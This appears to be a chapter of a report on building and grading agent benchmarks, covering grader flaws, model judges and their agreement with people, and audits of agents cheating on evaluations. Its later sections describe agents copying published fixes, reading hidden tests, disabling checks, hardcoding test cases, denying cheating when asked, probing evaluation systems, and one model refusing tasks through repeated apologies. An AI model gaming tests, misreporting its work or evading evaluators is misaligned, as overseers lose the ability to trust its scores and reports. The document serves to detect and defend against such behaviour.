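To find out how common such faults are in benchmarks that companies rely on, Zhu and colleagues collected 17 that major AI developers had used or that had won awards at academic conferences. They compiled the Agentic Benchmark Checklist from the known problems of these benchmarks, earlier evaluation frameworks and their own experience.

The checklist covers two kinds of validity. A benchmark has *task validity* when an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to measure. It has *outcome validity* when a pass from the grader means the agent completed the task. The checklist also covers reporting, including whether the developers disclose weaknesses they could not remove.

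Grading by comparing end states has three requirements. The expected result must include every state a successful agent could produce. The comparison must cover things that should stay the same as well as things that should change. And the required change must be complicated enough that an agent is unlikely to make it by accident.

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten of the benchmarks, giving one point for each requirement met, and ran experiments to confirm the problems they found. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in reporting. Some errors were as large as 100% of an agent's score. The ten were popular open-source benchmarks, not a random sample, and several have had repairs since 2025, so the counts are more useful for knowing what to look for than for estimating how many benchmarks are faulty today.

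The do-nothing agent that passed 38% of tau-bench's airline tasks broke the third requirement. The correct outcome in those tasks is an unchanged database, which an agent can produce by doing nothing. The problem was much smaller in retail, where only 6% of the tasks had this correct outcome. An agent with no understanding of airline policy could reach 40% on the airline set by also printing the database, which passes the tasks that are checked by searching for its text. The size of the error therefore depends on the mix of tasks, and an evaluator who has good reasons to add more requests that the agent should refuse can increase the error without noticing.

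Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether agents can exploit known weaknesses in web applications. One attack extracts information from a database by timing its replies. The attacker sends a query that tells the database to pause if, for example, the first letter of a password is "a", so a slow reply confirms the guess. CVE-Bench checked for this attack by searching the database's log for the pause command, `SLEEP`. But the command can appear in a logged query without running, so agents could pass by putting it anywhere in a query. This flaw raised scores by 32.5 percentage points.

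Another attack requires the application to contact a forbidden server. Agents passed this check in every trial run, which made Zhu and colleagues suspicious. The agents were on the same internal network as the server and could contact it themselves, without attacking the application. Closing that route lowered success rates by 10%. Together, the revisions reduced the overestimate by 33 percentage points, and cybersecurity experts confirmed the result. The total is probably less than the sum of the two effects because an agent only had to succeed at one of several attacks to pass.

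Both faults came from treating a sign of the attack as proof that it had worked. The `SLEEP` grader read a log of what the agent had sent, when it should have checked whether the database paused. A grader for the refund task would make the same mistake if it searched the tool log for a call to refund £25, because the call might have returned an error and no money would have reached the customer.

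### When to grade the path

Evaluators usually don't grade the steps an agent takes, because agents find correct solutions that nobody anticipated. An illustrative grader for a coding task in Anthropic's guide requires the agent to call a tool named `edit_file`. An agent that fixed the bug with a shell command would fail. A required sequence of steps also goes out of date whenever developers rename or merge tools.

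However, the end state doesn't show whether an agent met every requirement. If the shop's agent must confirm a customer's identity before discussing an order, the database looks the same whether or not it did so. The end state also wouldn't show that an agent had read another customer's medical notes, or had deleted a folder and restored it before the trial ended. Im cites a study by Rabinovich and colleagues of tau2-bench's airline tasks, in which 8 to 17% of the calls that changed data broke the airline's policy even though the final database matched the expected one.

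The evaluator needs to grade the agent's path when the rule is about the path, or when harm can occur and disappear before the task ends. The rule should be as narrow as possible. For the shop, it could be "a successful identity check for this customer comes before the first refund", which allows any other steps in any order. The grader should take its evidence from the tools' records, because an agent's statement that it verified the customer is no more reliable than its statement that it issued the refund.

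Sometimes a small change to the environment makes it unnecessary to read the path. For example, the identity tool can add a row to the database with the customer and the time whenever a check succeeds. The grader can then run a single query on the end state to confirm that the refund was issued and that the identity check came before it.

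## Grading work that no program can check

Suppose the shop's manager wants to know why so many orders arrive damaged. The agent gets a folder with last quarter's 60 complaints and has to write a one-page report that explains the main cause, gives the evidence, recommends a change and mentions any gaps in the data. A program can check that the report exists and fits on a page, but not whether the explanation is right, because two good reports may not share a single sentence.

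Much of what people ask agents to do can't be checked by a program. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) has 100 tasks built from patterns in more than 10 million requests to personal assistants, and code could verify the output of only ten. In most of the other 90, the agent has to write something or change a document, and the result can take many acceptable forms.

People can grade such work, but slowly. Labelling 2,458 individual criteria for *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) took about 500 hours of skilled labour, or roughly 12 minutes per criterion. Most evaluators therefore use a model to grade everything and have people grade a sample to find out how far they can trust the model.

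### How a model judge reaches a score

The evaluator first writes a *rubric*, a list of criteria that are each either true or false of the work. For the shop's report it might be:

1. The report names thin envelopes as the main cause of damage.
2. It supports this with the correct count, 34 of the 60 complaints.
3. It recommends a change to the packaging.
4. It mentions that the folder has no complaints from the last two weeks of the quarter.

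A criterion such as "the report is insightful" leaves each judge to decide what counts as insight. Peng and colleagues discarded about 6% of the criteria they collected from existing benchmarks because they were ambiguous or impossible to verify. One required the "most up-to-date" information without specifying a date.

The harness then gives the judge the rubric, the report and whatever else it needs to check the criteria. The judge returns a verdict on each criterion, usually with a short reason, and ordinary code combines the verdicts into a score.

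Koc and colleagues pass a task only if every criterion passes. *SLR-Eval* (2026), which asks agents to find and fix flaws in design proposals for software such as Linux and Kubernetes, uses weights instead. Its rubrics come from the problems that each project's experts raised when they reviewed the same proposal. A criterion scores 1 if the agent satisfies it, −1 if the agent contradicts it and 0 otherwise. Each criterion has a weight from 1 to 3, and a group of related criteria scores their weighted average. If the weights are 2, 1 and 3 and the agent satisfies the first and last criteria but neither satisfies nor contradicts the second, the group scores (2 + 0 + 3)/6, or 0.83. Groups combine in the same way into larger groups and finally into the task's score. Points the experts never raised don't affect the score, because they may be good points that the experts missed.

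The choice of weights mattered little there, since weighting every criterion equally produced almost the same ranking of agents (a rank correlation of 0.993). Adding or removing a criterion, however, can greatly change the pass rate. In one ShellBench task, the agent has to recommend a restaurant and name the files that settle the budget and the timing. Of 846 attempts, 828 chose the right restaurant but only 220 passed, and 518 failed solely because they did not name the required files. Without that requirement, the pass rate would have been 87% instead of 26%. The instruction asked for the files, so the failures are fair, but a reader who saw only the 26% would badly underestimate how well agents choose restaurants.

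### Showing the judge more than the agent's summary

The agent may end its report with "I read all 60 complaints" after opening 20, and a judge that sees only the report cannot detect this. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) therefore argues that a judge should reread files, query databases and rerun critical steps before reaching a verdict.

The judge needs tools to do this. In ShellBench, the judge is an agent that opens the submitted file or inspects the application. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), such a judge graded a text-editing task by reading the transcript, inspecting the finished workspace and confirming that the output matched the expected file across a million rows.

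It takes fewer resources to measure the relevant fact with a program and give the result to the judge. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) records which files' contents reached the agent. The judge compares this list with the agent's final message and report. It labels a trial "overclaimed" if the agent says it read files in full, never accessed at least one of them, and doesn't qualify the claim anywhere. For the shop's report, the harness could give the judge a list of the complaints the agent opened.

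A judge grading software may also need to use it. *Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) grades coding agents on 11 dimensions. Four of these need evidence from the running program, and the other seven need only the source code. In one task, an agent wrote the server's functions and the code to call them, but left a placeholder where the pages and forms should have been. Tests of the functions might well have passed, but a user could not have done anything with the application.

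A judge with access to the files can still be biased, and *Grounded but Not Immune* is about confirmation bias in this kind of judge. Advani's useful test for undue trust in the agent is to grade the same trials again without the agent's closing message, or with only the user's requests and the tool results. If many verdicts change when only the closing message is removed, the judge was probably relying on the agent's claims.

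### Making the judge repeatable

A provider can update a judge model without notice, so the evaluator should use a fixed version and record it. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), which grades summaries of clinical evidence, records the judge model, its configuration and the versions of the prompt, rubric and scoring code with every score. Anyone who changes any of these has to re-grade the old trials before comparing them with new ones.

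Asking for one judgement at a time also helps. Anthropic recommends a separate judge for each dimension of a task, and ShellBench's judge assesses one criterion per turn. Peng and colleagues found that putting several criteria in one request saves money but lowers accuracy.

The judge also needs an option for cases it cannot decide. Anthropic suggests instructing it to return "Unknown" when the information is insufficient, since a judge that has to choose may invent a reason. Koc and colleagues mark a trial as unresolved if no criterion fails but one is ambiguous, and count it as not passing. Evaluators who do this should report how many trials were unresolved, because a large number suggests a vague criterion or missing evidence.

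Repeated judgements reduce the effect of chance. *SLR-Eval* uses three judge models from different companies, runs each three times and takes the median of the nine verdicts. Across 39,698 decisions on whether an agent had satisfied a criterion, two verdicts on the same decision agreed 94% of the time on average, and all nine agreed 86% of the time. Voting can't correct a mistake that most of the judges share. Peng and colleagues also found that each extra vote helps less than the one before.

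The evaluator should publish the judge's prompt, because small rules in it change the scores. The prompt in *SLR-Eval* tells the judge to accept any wording with the same meaning but not to infer anything the agent did not state. An evaluator who left out the second rule would probably give the same work more points.

### Checking the judge against people

A repeatable judge can still be wrong every time, so the evaluator has to compare its verdicts with people's. Koc and colleagues had annotators grade 290 of the cases the judge had decided, without seeing its verdicts. Of these, 278 had a majority label, or a single label where only one person had graded.

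| | People: pass | People: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge: pass** | 186 | 12 | 198 |
| **Judge: fail** | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| **Total** | 202 | 76 | 278 |

The judge and the people agreed on 186 + 64 = 250 decisions, or 89.9%. Some of that agreement would occur by luck. The judge passed 71.2% of the decisions and the people passed 72.7%, so if their verdicts were unrelated, both would pass 51.8% of the time and both would fail 7.9% of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

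κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.899 − 0.596) / (1 − 0.596) = 0.75

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters most when nearly everything passes. If people pass 95 of 100 reports, a judge that passes every report without reading it agrees with them 95% of the time and has a kappa of 0. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared three judge models on whether research plans had ethical problems. The judges agreed on over 90% of the plans, but kappa was below 0.25 because almost all the plans had none. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity* and concluded that plain agreement systematically overstates how well judges can tell good work from bad.

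ShellBench's safety criteria, such as whether the agent kept private information out of an email, show a milder version of the same problem. People confirmed 81 of the judge's 84 passes but only 10 of its 17 fails. These counts again give 90% agreement, but a kappa of 0.61.

Errors on single criteria also add up over a task. In the table, the judge failed 16 of the 202 criteria that people passed, or 7.9%. If these errors were independent, work that met all seven of its criteria would pass only 56% of the time. The real figure is probably higher, because Koc and colleagues chose the sample partly by verdict, which may have over-represented fails, and because errors on the same piece of work tend to occur together. They did not compare the judge's verdicts with people's on whole tasks. An evaluator who uses all-or-nothing scoring should make that comparison, because the published score is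 based on whole-task verdicts.

A judge's measured agreement with people also depends on who the people are. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge with two groups who had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with those of three experts, but only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. At least two people who know the shop should grade the shop's report, and the evaluator should state how often they disagree. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) finds that merging the labels of people who disagree can make a judge appear to match or surpass them.

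Evaluators usually adjust the judge's prompt after seeing its mistakes on some examples, so the prompt will look better on those examples than on new ones. *FrontierVideo* (2026) keeps the tuning examples separate and freezes the prompt, rubric and weights before the comparison. It also reports false passes and false rejections separately, which is worth copying because the two errors do different kinds of harm.

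### Agreement on design work and other long tasks

*SLR-Eval* includes one of the more careful agreement studies on agents' work. Two human reviewers independently graded 28 anonymous responses from three agents, on 14 tasks covering all seven of the benchmark's software projects. That made 852 decisions. Each reviewer had the same rubric and responses as the judges.

| Comparison | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
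|---|---|---|
| One reviewer with the other | 89.6% | 0.75 |
| One model verdict with one reviewer, on average | 89.9% | 0.74 |
| Majority of nine model verdicts with each reviewer | 92.4% and 89.7% | 0.80 and 0.74 |
| Majority of nine, where the reviewers agreed | 95.8% | 0.89 |

A single model verdict was therefore about as close to a person's as two people's verdicts were to each other. In all 32 cases where the panel of judges contradicted both reviewers, it refused credit that they had given, so the benchmark's absolute scores are probably a little low. Comparisons between agents are less affected, but they can still be wrong. The panel put the two agents on each task in the same order as one reviewer did on 12 of the 14 tasks, and as the other did on 11. Because the judges and the reviewers all used the same rubric, the study can't show whether the rubric describes a good design review.

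Results on other kinds of work are similar. For survey articles written by agents, *DeepSurvey* (2026) reports an average kappa of 0.65 between judge and expert and 0.70 between experts. For research ideas, where experts agree less, *InsightPro* (2026) found a correlation of 0.57 among three experts and 0.59 between GPT-6 Astra and the experts. Weaker judges had lower correlations with the experts, down to 0.43.

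Long transcripts are harder to grade. Peng and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on satisfied criteria and its accuracy on unsatisfied ones. The best judge reached 94.7% on research reports, which averaged about 7,000 tokens (word fragments), and 89.4% on coding transcripts, which averaged about 49,000. In an example based on a real error, an agent had hidden instructions not to reveal secret keys or mention the rule itself. It refused to reveal a key but cited the rule as its reason. The judge still said the agent had kept its instructions hidden, because it had protected the key. The models tested were from the first half of 2026, and newer ones may well do better. But *AgentJudgeBench*, which tests judges on agents' tool calls, found that judges of every size levelled off at 77 to 82% accuracy on hard tasks when they had no correct answer to compare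 with.

### How stable a judged score can be

In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) tested how much a score that comes mostly from a model judge changes when the whole evaluation is repeated. AgentLens runs 16 Java programming scenarios, each with a relaxed and an irritable simulated user, for a total of 32 trials. The judge grades each trial on the end result, compliance with instructions, avoidable mistakes, pleasantness and use of tools. Programs supply a sixth score, the share of trials that pass tests and other formal checks. The final score is the plain average of the six, out of 100.

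Podivilov and colleagues ran one configuration, the model GLM-5.1 on their own servers, five times. The average score was 67.28, with a standard deviation of 0.94. Formal verification accounted for 60.5% of the variance, avoidable mistakes for 18.1% and the end result for 16.2%. Half of the 32 trials passed the formal checks in some repeats and failed them in others.

The part graded by programs varied most. The programs were probably consistent, but each repeat ran the agent again, and on borderline tasks it sometimes finished and sometimes didn't. A formal check gives full credit or none, so one changed result out of 32 moves the final score by about half a point. A judge can rate both attempts "tolerable" and leave the score unchanged. These results are good evidence that judged scores need not make an evaluation noisy, although some of the steadiness may come from a coarse scale that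 misses real differences.

The experiment can't separate the judge's variation from the agent's, because both could change in every repeat. Separating them would require grading the same transcripts several times. Five repeats also give only a rough estimate. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.7. Podivilov and colleagues chose a middling model to expose variation, and a stronger or weaker one could vary less. The standard deviation also doesn't account for changes in conditions. The same model scored 60.6 through an outside provider, a gap of about seven standard deviations. Stable scores don't show that the judge was right, either. Podivilov and colleagues acknowledge that they have only small, informal comparisons with human graders and have not yet done a formal study.

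### How far a score depends on its judge

There is good evidence that a judged score reflects the judge's taste as well as the agent's work. Podivilov and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the same pairs of trials, in which agents built on those two models had done the same tasks. The judges chose different winners in 23% of the comparisons. In 18%, each preferred the agent from its own family, and in 5%, each preferred the other's. Pleasantness, the most subjective dimension, produced half of this bias. Both judges still preferred the GPT-5.5 agent overall.

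ShellBench's judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, is also one of the models the benchmark ranks. It came third with 61.4%, behind GPT-6 Astra with 62.5% and Claude Fable 5.2 with 61.9%. Even a slight bias toward its own writing style could have changed the order of the top three, but it would not explain the gap of more than 40 points between them and the last model.

The choice of judge also matters more for some questions than for others. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) asked four other models to repeat 305 narrow judgements on whether a coding agent had kept something. Three matched the original verdict on at least 301, while the weakest, GPT-6 Luna, matched it on 237. The three strong judges in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* reached a kappa of only 0.37 to 0.42 with one another on whether research plans met their rubrics.

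Refusing to use judges has drawbacks too. An evaluation limited to what programs can check would drop nine tenths of ShellBench and all of *SLR-Eval*, and its score would cover only the part of an agent's work that is easy to test. Programs also depend on the judgement of whoever wrote them, as the faulty graders in SWE-bench and CVE-Bench show. A judge's written reasons can also help correct a misleading score. Kimi K2.6 came last in AgentLens with 28.1, but the reviews showed that most of its failed tool calls came from a fault at the provider, which was garbling the model's requests.

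The reply seems stronger for large differences and narrow criteria, while the objection seems stronger for small differences and matters of taste. An evaluator can check which case applies by having a second judge, from a different company, grade the same trials. *EvidenceAgentBench* plans such a check and recalculates every agent's average under each judge. If two agents swap ranks when the judge changes, the evaluator should report them as tied.

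## Finding passes earned without doing the task

Suppose the evaluator leaves the reference script for the refund task in the agent's container by mistake. The agent looks through the files before it starts, finds the script and runs it. The script refunds £25 for item 2, adds the line to refunds.csv and changes nothing else, so the grader passes the trial even though the agent never read the customer's message. A stricter check of the end state wouldn't help, because the end state is correct.

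In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) use the term *unearned pass* for a trial in which the agent gets full credit but its solution doesn't reflect the ability that the task is meant to measure. They audited 3,810 passing trials from five benchmarks. On SWE-bench Pro, a newer set of coding tasks from real projects, Claude Fable 5 cheated in at least one passing trial on 73% of the tasks they compared, up from 24% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.7. The figure then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1 and zero for GPT-6 Astra. The models did not all have the same access to the network or to the projects' history, so stricter limits on access may explain part of the fall.

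### How an agent gets credit without the work

Solutions to tasks built from past events are easy to look up because someone has already published them. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit in which Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, examined 731 trials by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. In 57% of them, the agent found the accepted fix on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it found the fix in the project's git history, which came with the task's files.

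Answers also end up in the environment by accident. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI evaluation centre, reports one case in which agents found a solution in a configuration file. *SlackBench* (2026), which tests agents on collaborative software projects, gave its agents a GitHub access token during development. The token also opened the benchmark's private repository, and a few agents used it to fetch the reference answers.

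Sometimes the scaffold supplies the answer, even if the model does nothing wrong. The Terminal-Bench team found one leaderboard entry that stored encrypted solutions inside the agent program. Another entry uploaded each task's tests during setup, which its makers described as an accident. A third wrote a file of notes for the agent at the start of each trial, and in several trials it downloaded the solution into that file.

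An agent can also pass a check without doing the task it was meant to verify. In one CVE-Bench task, the agent had to use a particular software flaw to make a server unresponsive. GPT-4o instead flooded the server with data until it stopped responding, and passed because the grader checked only whether the server responded. Repairing a benchmark doesn't always remove such gaps. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined SWE-bench Pro V2, released after 404 hours of repairs, and found wrong solutions that pass the tests for 23 of 100 sampled tasks. One solution was supposed to rewrite database queries in general but contained only a table of the 16 queries in the tests.

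### Writing down what is allowed

An unexpected solution may still be a good one, like the airline-policy loophole that Claude Opus 4.5 found for a customer. Other cases are harder to judge. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) found SWE-bench Verified tasks whose bug report already contains the complete fix. An agent that copies the fix is only following its instructions, and the paper calls this "arguably allowable", but the task then measures very little.

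CAISI's *AI models can cheat on evaluations* uses the evaluator's intent as the standard for validity, whether or not the model understood it was doing something wrong. This is the right standard for deciding what a score means, but the intent must be specific enough to apply, and people who agree on a general definition can still disagree about cases. Two of Luo's team independently labelled 39 trials as legitimate or unearned. They agreed on 34, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.25 because most trials fell into the same category. One labeller was consistently stricter than the other.

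A written rule settles many of these cases before anyone sees the scores. For the refund task, it might be:

> The agent may read the order and anything in /shop. It must issue the refund through the refund tool. It may not read or change the grader, the reference solution or the work of earlier trials. If the agent breaks this rule, the trial counts as failed.

The second sentence matters if the agent's file tool can reach the database. The agent could then add the refund row directly and leave a perfect end state, but in the real shop the customer would receive no money.

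Rules can be too broad as well as too narrow. CAISI had told agents on CVE-Bench not to look up any additional information about the flaw, although it considered it reasonable to download the program's source code, as human researchers often do. The new rule permits the source code but forbids published analyses and attacks. Under Terminal-Bench's rule, a trial scores zero if the model exploits a loophole, but the team removes the whole submission if the submitter alters the benchmark or gives the agent task-specific information.

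### CAISI's search through old transcripts

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes how it searched transcripts collected for other purposes to find out how often its own agents had cheated. There were too many transcripts for people to read, so CAISI used models as reviewers. Each reviewer received the transcript, the original score, the intended solution and a rubric of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples of what did and did not count. For each detection, the reviewer returned a confidence score from 1 to 10, a reason and the numbers of the relevant messages. CAISI averaged the scores of several reviewers and kept detections with an average of at least 5. People then checked every case of successful cheating.

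When the reviewers weren't given the intended solution, they often mistook ordinary work for cheating. This was particularly true on security tasks, where the agent has to find a hidden string called a *flag* that designers hide in many different ways.

In CAISI's published chart for Cybench, a set of 40 such tasks from past competitions, GPT-5 passed three times by finding a flag or walkthrough online, and o3 did so once. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 passed two tasks after reading a newer version of the code, and o4-mini passed five with changes that satisfied the tests without properly fixing the bug. One of those changes disabled the failing check. Claude Opus 4 looked at later changes in some projects' history but never at the fix it needed.

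Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI, report that models cheated successfully in 0.3% of transcripts on Cybench, 0.1% and 0.2% for the two kinds of cheating on SWE-bench Verified, and 4.8% on an internal version of CVE-Bench. They present these rates as lower bounds. Failed attempts were much more common. Every model tried to guess a Cybench flag at least once, and none succeeded.

In a later study of Cybench, *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) found far more cheating. They gave 22 models web search tools and 23 of the tasks, with no instruction against looking up answers. Of 506 trials, 210 passed, and 78 of those passes (15% of all trials) involved cheating. Newer models and dedicated search tools probably explain part of the difference from CAISI's 0.3%. The definition of cheating also matters, because the researchers disqualified a pass if the agent had searched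 for the challenge or its competition by name, even if they could not confirm that it had opened a solution. Some of those agents may have found nothing useful and solved the task themselves.

### What the UK AI Security Institute found

AISI's earlier study, *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, looked mainly at the opposite error, failures that don't reflect a lack of ability. It covered 6,390 transcripts from nine models, each of which attempted 71 security tasks ten times. The team read a sample of failed trials, then used programs to search more transcripts for the same patterns.

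In the full case study, AISI reports that one model refused to engage in at least 30% of its trials. It typically submitted an apology through the flag-submission tool, repeatedly, for about 800 messages, so its pass rate couldn't show whether it was able to do those tasks. Three other models tended to stop working after a while and ask for help or declare the task impossible. The study was not designed to find unearned passes, and its team read only failed trials by hand.

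In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026), a model monitored the reasoning and actions of agents in security tasks with a defined scope and rules. Every model tested tried to cheat in some trials. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that five models were tested and that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of its trials. The agents searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that were not their target, and probed the evaluation software for the answer. More capable models did not clearly cheat more or less often, which AISI attributes to differences in training.

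These figures count attempts, so they don't show that AISI's published scores are too high. AISI reviews transcripts by hand for all its published capability results and knows of no successful cheating in them.

### What a transcript can miss

AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases. Kouremetis and colleagues found that their model judge worked well on short transcripts but overlooked signs of cheating in those with more than 100 messages, where a search for flag files at step 200 was easy to miss. They added a program that looked for suspicious commands and search terms, had the judge reconsider cases where the two disagreed, and sent unresolved cases to a person.

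Asking the agent whether it cheated is not enough to find these passes. When AISI asked models about trials in which they had tried to cheat, the models did not reliably admit it, and they described the action as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was also poor evidence because it often did not mention the cheating, and Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the action in question.

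Some evidence is outside the transcript. In one AISI test, a misconfigured task was impossible to solve, and the agent set off a security alert by running code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. AISI's security team also discovered the more serious incident of July 2026 through unusual data transfers, according to AISI's incident report. If a scaffold fetches the answer before the model's first message, a transcript of the model's messages and tool calls may not show where the answer came from.

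It is therefore better to have the environment record some violations itself. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) adapts 89 Terminal-Bench tasks so that the environment detects when an agent opens a hidden solution or reads the tests. Every detection is a real access, so nobody has to interpret the agent's behaviour. But the benchmark covers only those two kinds of cheating, and its rates are also lower bounds.

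Transcripts are still worth reading, because no environment can record a kind of cheating that nobody anticipated. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark designed to make cheating on programming tasks easy, found that a model judge was highly effective at detecting it in clear cases.

### Defences, in order

Even a team that has never caught an agent cheating needs defences. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that in April 2026, Berkeley researchers obtained near-perfect scores on most of eight well-known benchmarks without solving the tasks.

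The evaluator should begin by grading outside the agent's environment. When a refund trial ends, the harness stops the agent, copies out the database and the /shop folder, and runs the grader in a separate container with its own expected values. SWE-bench Verified has part of this protection because its harness restores the test files before grading. CAISI found several models editing those tests, but the edits did not improve their results.

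The next step is to keep answers and tests out of the agent's reach. For a coding task, Cursor's harness deletes the project's history before the agent starts, creates a new repository with a single commit, and restores the original only for scoring. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* found that all four agent benchmarks it used were vulnerable to some degree, through leaked history or web searches, and its team removed the history from the affected images. *SlackBench* will release its full set of reference answers only to researchers who ask.

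Blocking the shortcut that one agent used may leave another open. Luo and colleagues blocked access to a fix in one task's git history and confirmed that the original agent's command now failed. But a readable copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere in the image, and an agent read it in one of seven new attempts. The evaluator should therefore run new agents after a repair and review their passes. The new runs also show whether agents can still solve the task. In a robot-modelling task, three models had passed by downloading a published description of the robot. With the network closed, only Fable 5 passed, in one of its three attempts.

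The agent should also be told the rules. Kouremetis and colleagues repeated their tests with two versions of an instruction against cheating. The plain version reduced the share of trials with attempted cheating from 33.0% to 18.6%, and the severe version, which listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure, reduced it to 8.5%. The average share of tasks that models passed without cheating rose from 26.1% to 36.0% with the plain version and 34.4% with the severe one, so the instructions did not make agents too cautious to do the work. Even under the severe version, eight models had at least one disqualified pass, and seven that had not previously looked for answers in their own container began to do so.

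Limiting network access makes some of these rules enforceable. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes a new policy of running coding evaluations fully offline and letting agents in security evaluations install packages and visit a list of approved sites. Security agents have legitimate uses for the internet, such as reading documentation or looking up the factors of a large number, so a complete block could understate what they can do in practice. The benchmark's documentation should state what network access the evaluator allows. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while others ran it without, and discovered the difference only by reading transcripts.

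After the run, the evaluator should review passes as well as failures. Terminal-Bench now requires transcripts for all passing trials on its leaderboard and has a model judge check each one, and submitters can challenge the judge's findings. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends also logging the grader's input, rubric and decision, which helps a reviewer see why a doubtful trial passed. If violations are rare, a person can confirm and remove them. If they are common, CAISI suggests making the check part of the scoring.

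### How disqualified trials change a ranking

The last defence is to report the score both with and without disqualified trials. In the study by Kouremetis and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each attempted 23 tasks once, with no instruction against cheating, and each passed 19. Opus cheated in 15 trials, including 11 of its passes, and GPT-5.5 cheated in five, including four of its passes. Disqualifying those trials leaves Opus with eight passes and GPT-5.5 with 15.

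| Treatment of trials with cheating | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original result | 19/23 (83%) | 19/23 (83%) | Tied |
| Count as failures | 8/23 (35%) | 15/23 (65%) | GPT-5.5 |
| Leave out | 8/8 (100%) | 15/18 (83%) | Opus 4.8 |

Excluding trials in which an agent looked up the answer removes different tasks for each agent. If an agent tends to do this on hard tasks, its remaining tasks are easier, so cheating more can raise its score. Counting these trials as failures avoids this problem but can understate ability, because the agent might have been able to solve the task without looking up the answer.

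That seems to have happened with Opus. With the plain instruction against cheating, it passed 20 of the 23 tasks, all without cheating, while GPT-5.5 passed 17. Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that two runs of the same model can differ by about four tasks by chance, so the new gap of three is too small to rank the models. Opus's rise from eight clean passes to 20 is much too large to attribute to chance.

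Cursor's results are similar. Its audit found that 63% of Opus 4.8's successful trials on SWE-bench Pro had retrieved the fix. Those trials accounted for about 55 percentage points of its 87.1% score, but sealing the environment lowered the score by only 14 points, to 73.0%, so Opus could probably have fixed most of those bugs without retrieving the answer. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, depended more on the open environment and fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. On SWE-bench Multilingual, it dropped from ninth to last among the 18 configurations tested.

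Sometimes no way of scoring cheating gives a usable result. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Excluding the trials with cheating gave 71 hours, but the 95% interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours because several informative long tasks then had no data. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

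The safest headline score counts disqualified trials as failures and comes from a run in which the prompt stated the rule and the environment enforced it as far as possible. The evaluator should publish the original score beside it, with each agent's number of disqualified passes and disqualified failures, so that readers can calculate the other versions. If many trials are disqualified, repairing the environment and running every agent again is better than arguing over which score is right.

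## Fixing the model, the scaffold and the computing resources

In their September 2026 launch tables, Anthropic reported a score of 26.9% for Claude Opus 5 on AutomationBench, and Meta reported 50.3%. Marie (2026) compared these tables in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* and suspects that the two companies used different benchmark revisions, scaffolds, tools, budgets or scoring. Both tables put Opus 5 ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, by 7.3 points in Anthropic's and 3.6 in Meta's, even though both models scored roughly twice as high in Meta's. Comparing one model's score from Anthropic's table with the other's from Meta's would be meaningless.

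Even with a sound task and a sound grader, the evaluator therefore has to fix and record the conditions in which the agent works.

### The model behind the name

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine benchmarks of coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 trials cost about $40,000. They wanted to compare models, scaffolds and benchmarks together. Earlier results rarely allowed this, because only two of the nine benchmarks had results for four or more of these models with the same scaffold. Their evaluation harness accepts any agent that provides a single Python function that takes tasks and returns answers. It can run hundreds of trials at once, each in its own container or virtual machine, and it logs the tokens and cost of every model call. Running trials in parallel cut evaluation time from weeks to hours.

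Even with one harness, it was hard to keep the model the same. On the day a newer version of DeepSeek R1 was released, Together AI, which hosts models, began serving it under the old name. Evaluations run there before and after that day tested different models, although their settings looked identical. By default, OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many hosts, could send one call to a host that stored the model's weights in 8 bits per number and the next to a host that used 4. Using fewer bits makes a model cheaper to run but can change its answers. In the AgentLens study of judged scores, GLM-5.1 scored about seven points lower through an outside provider than on the team's own servers.

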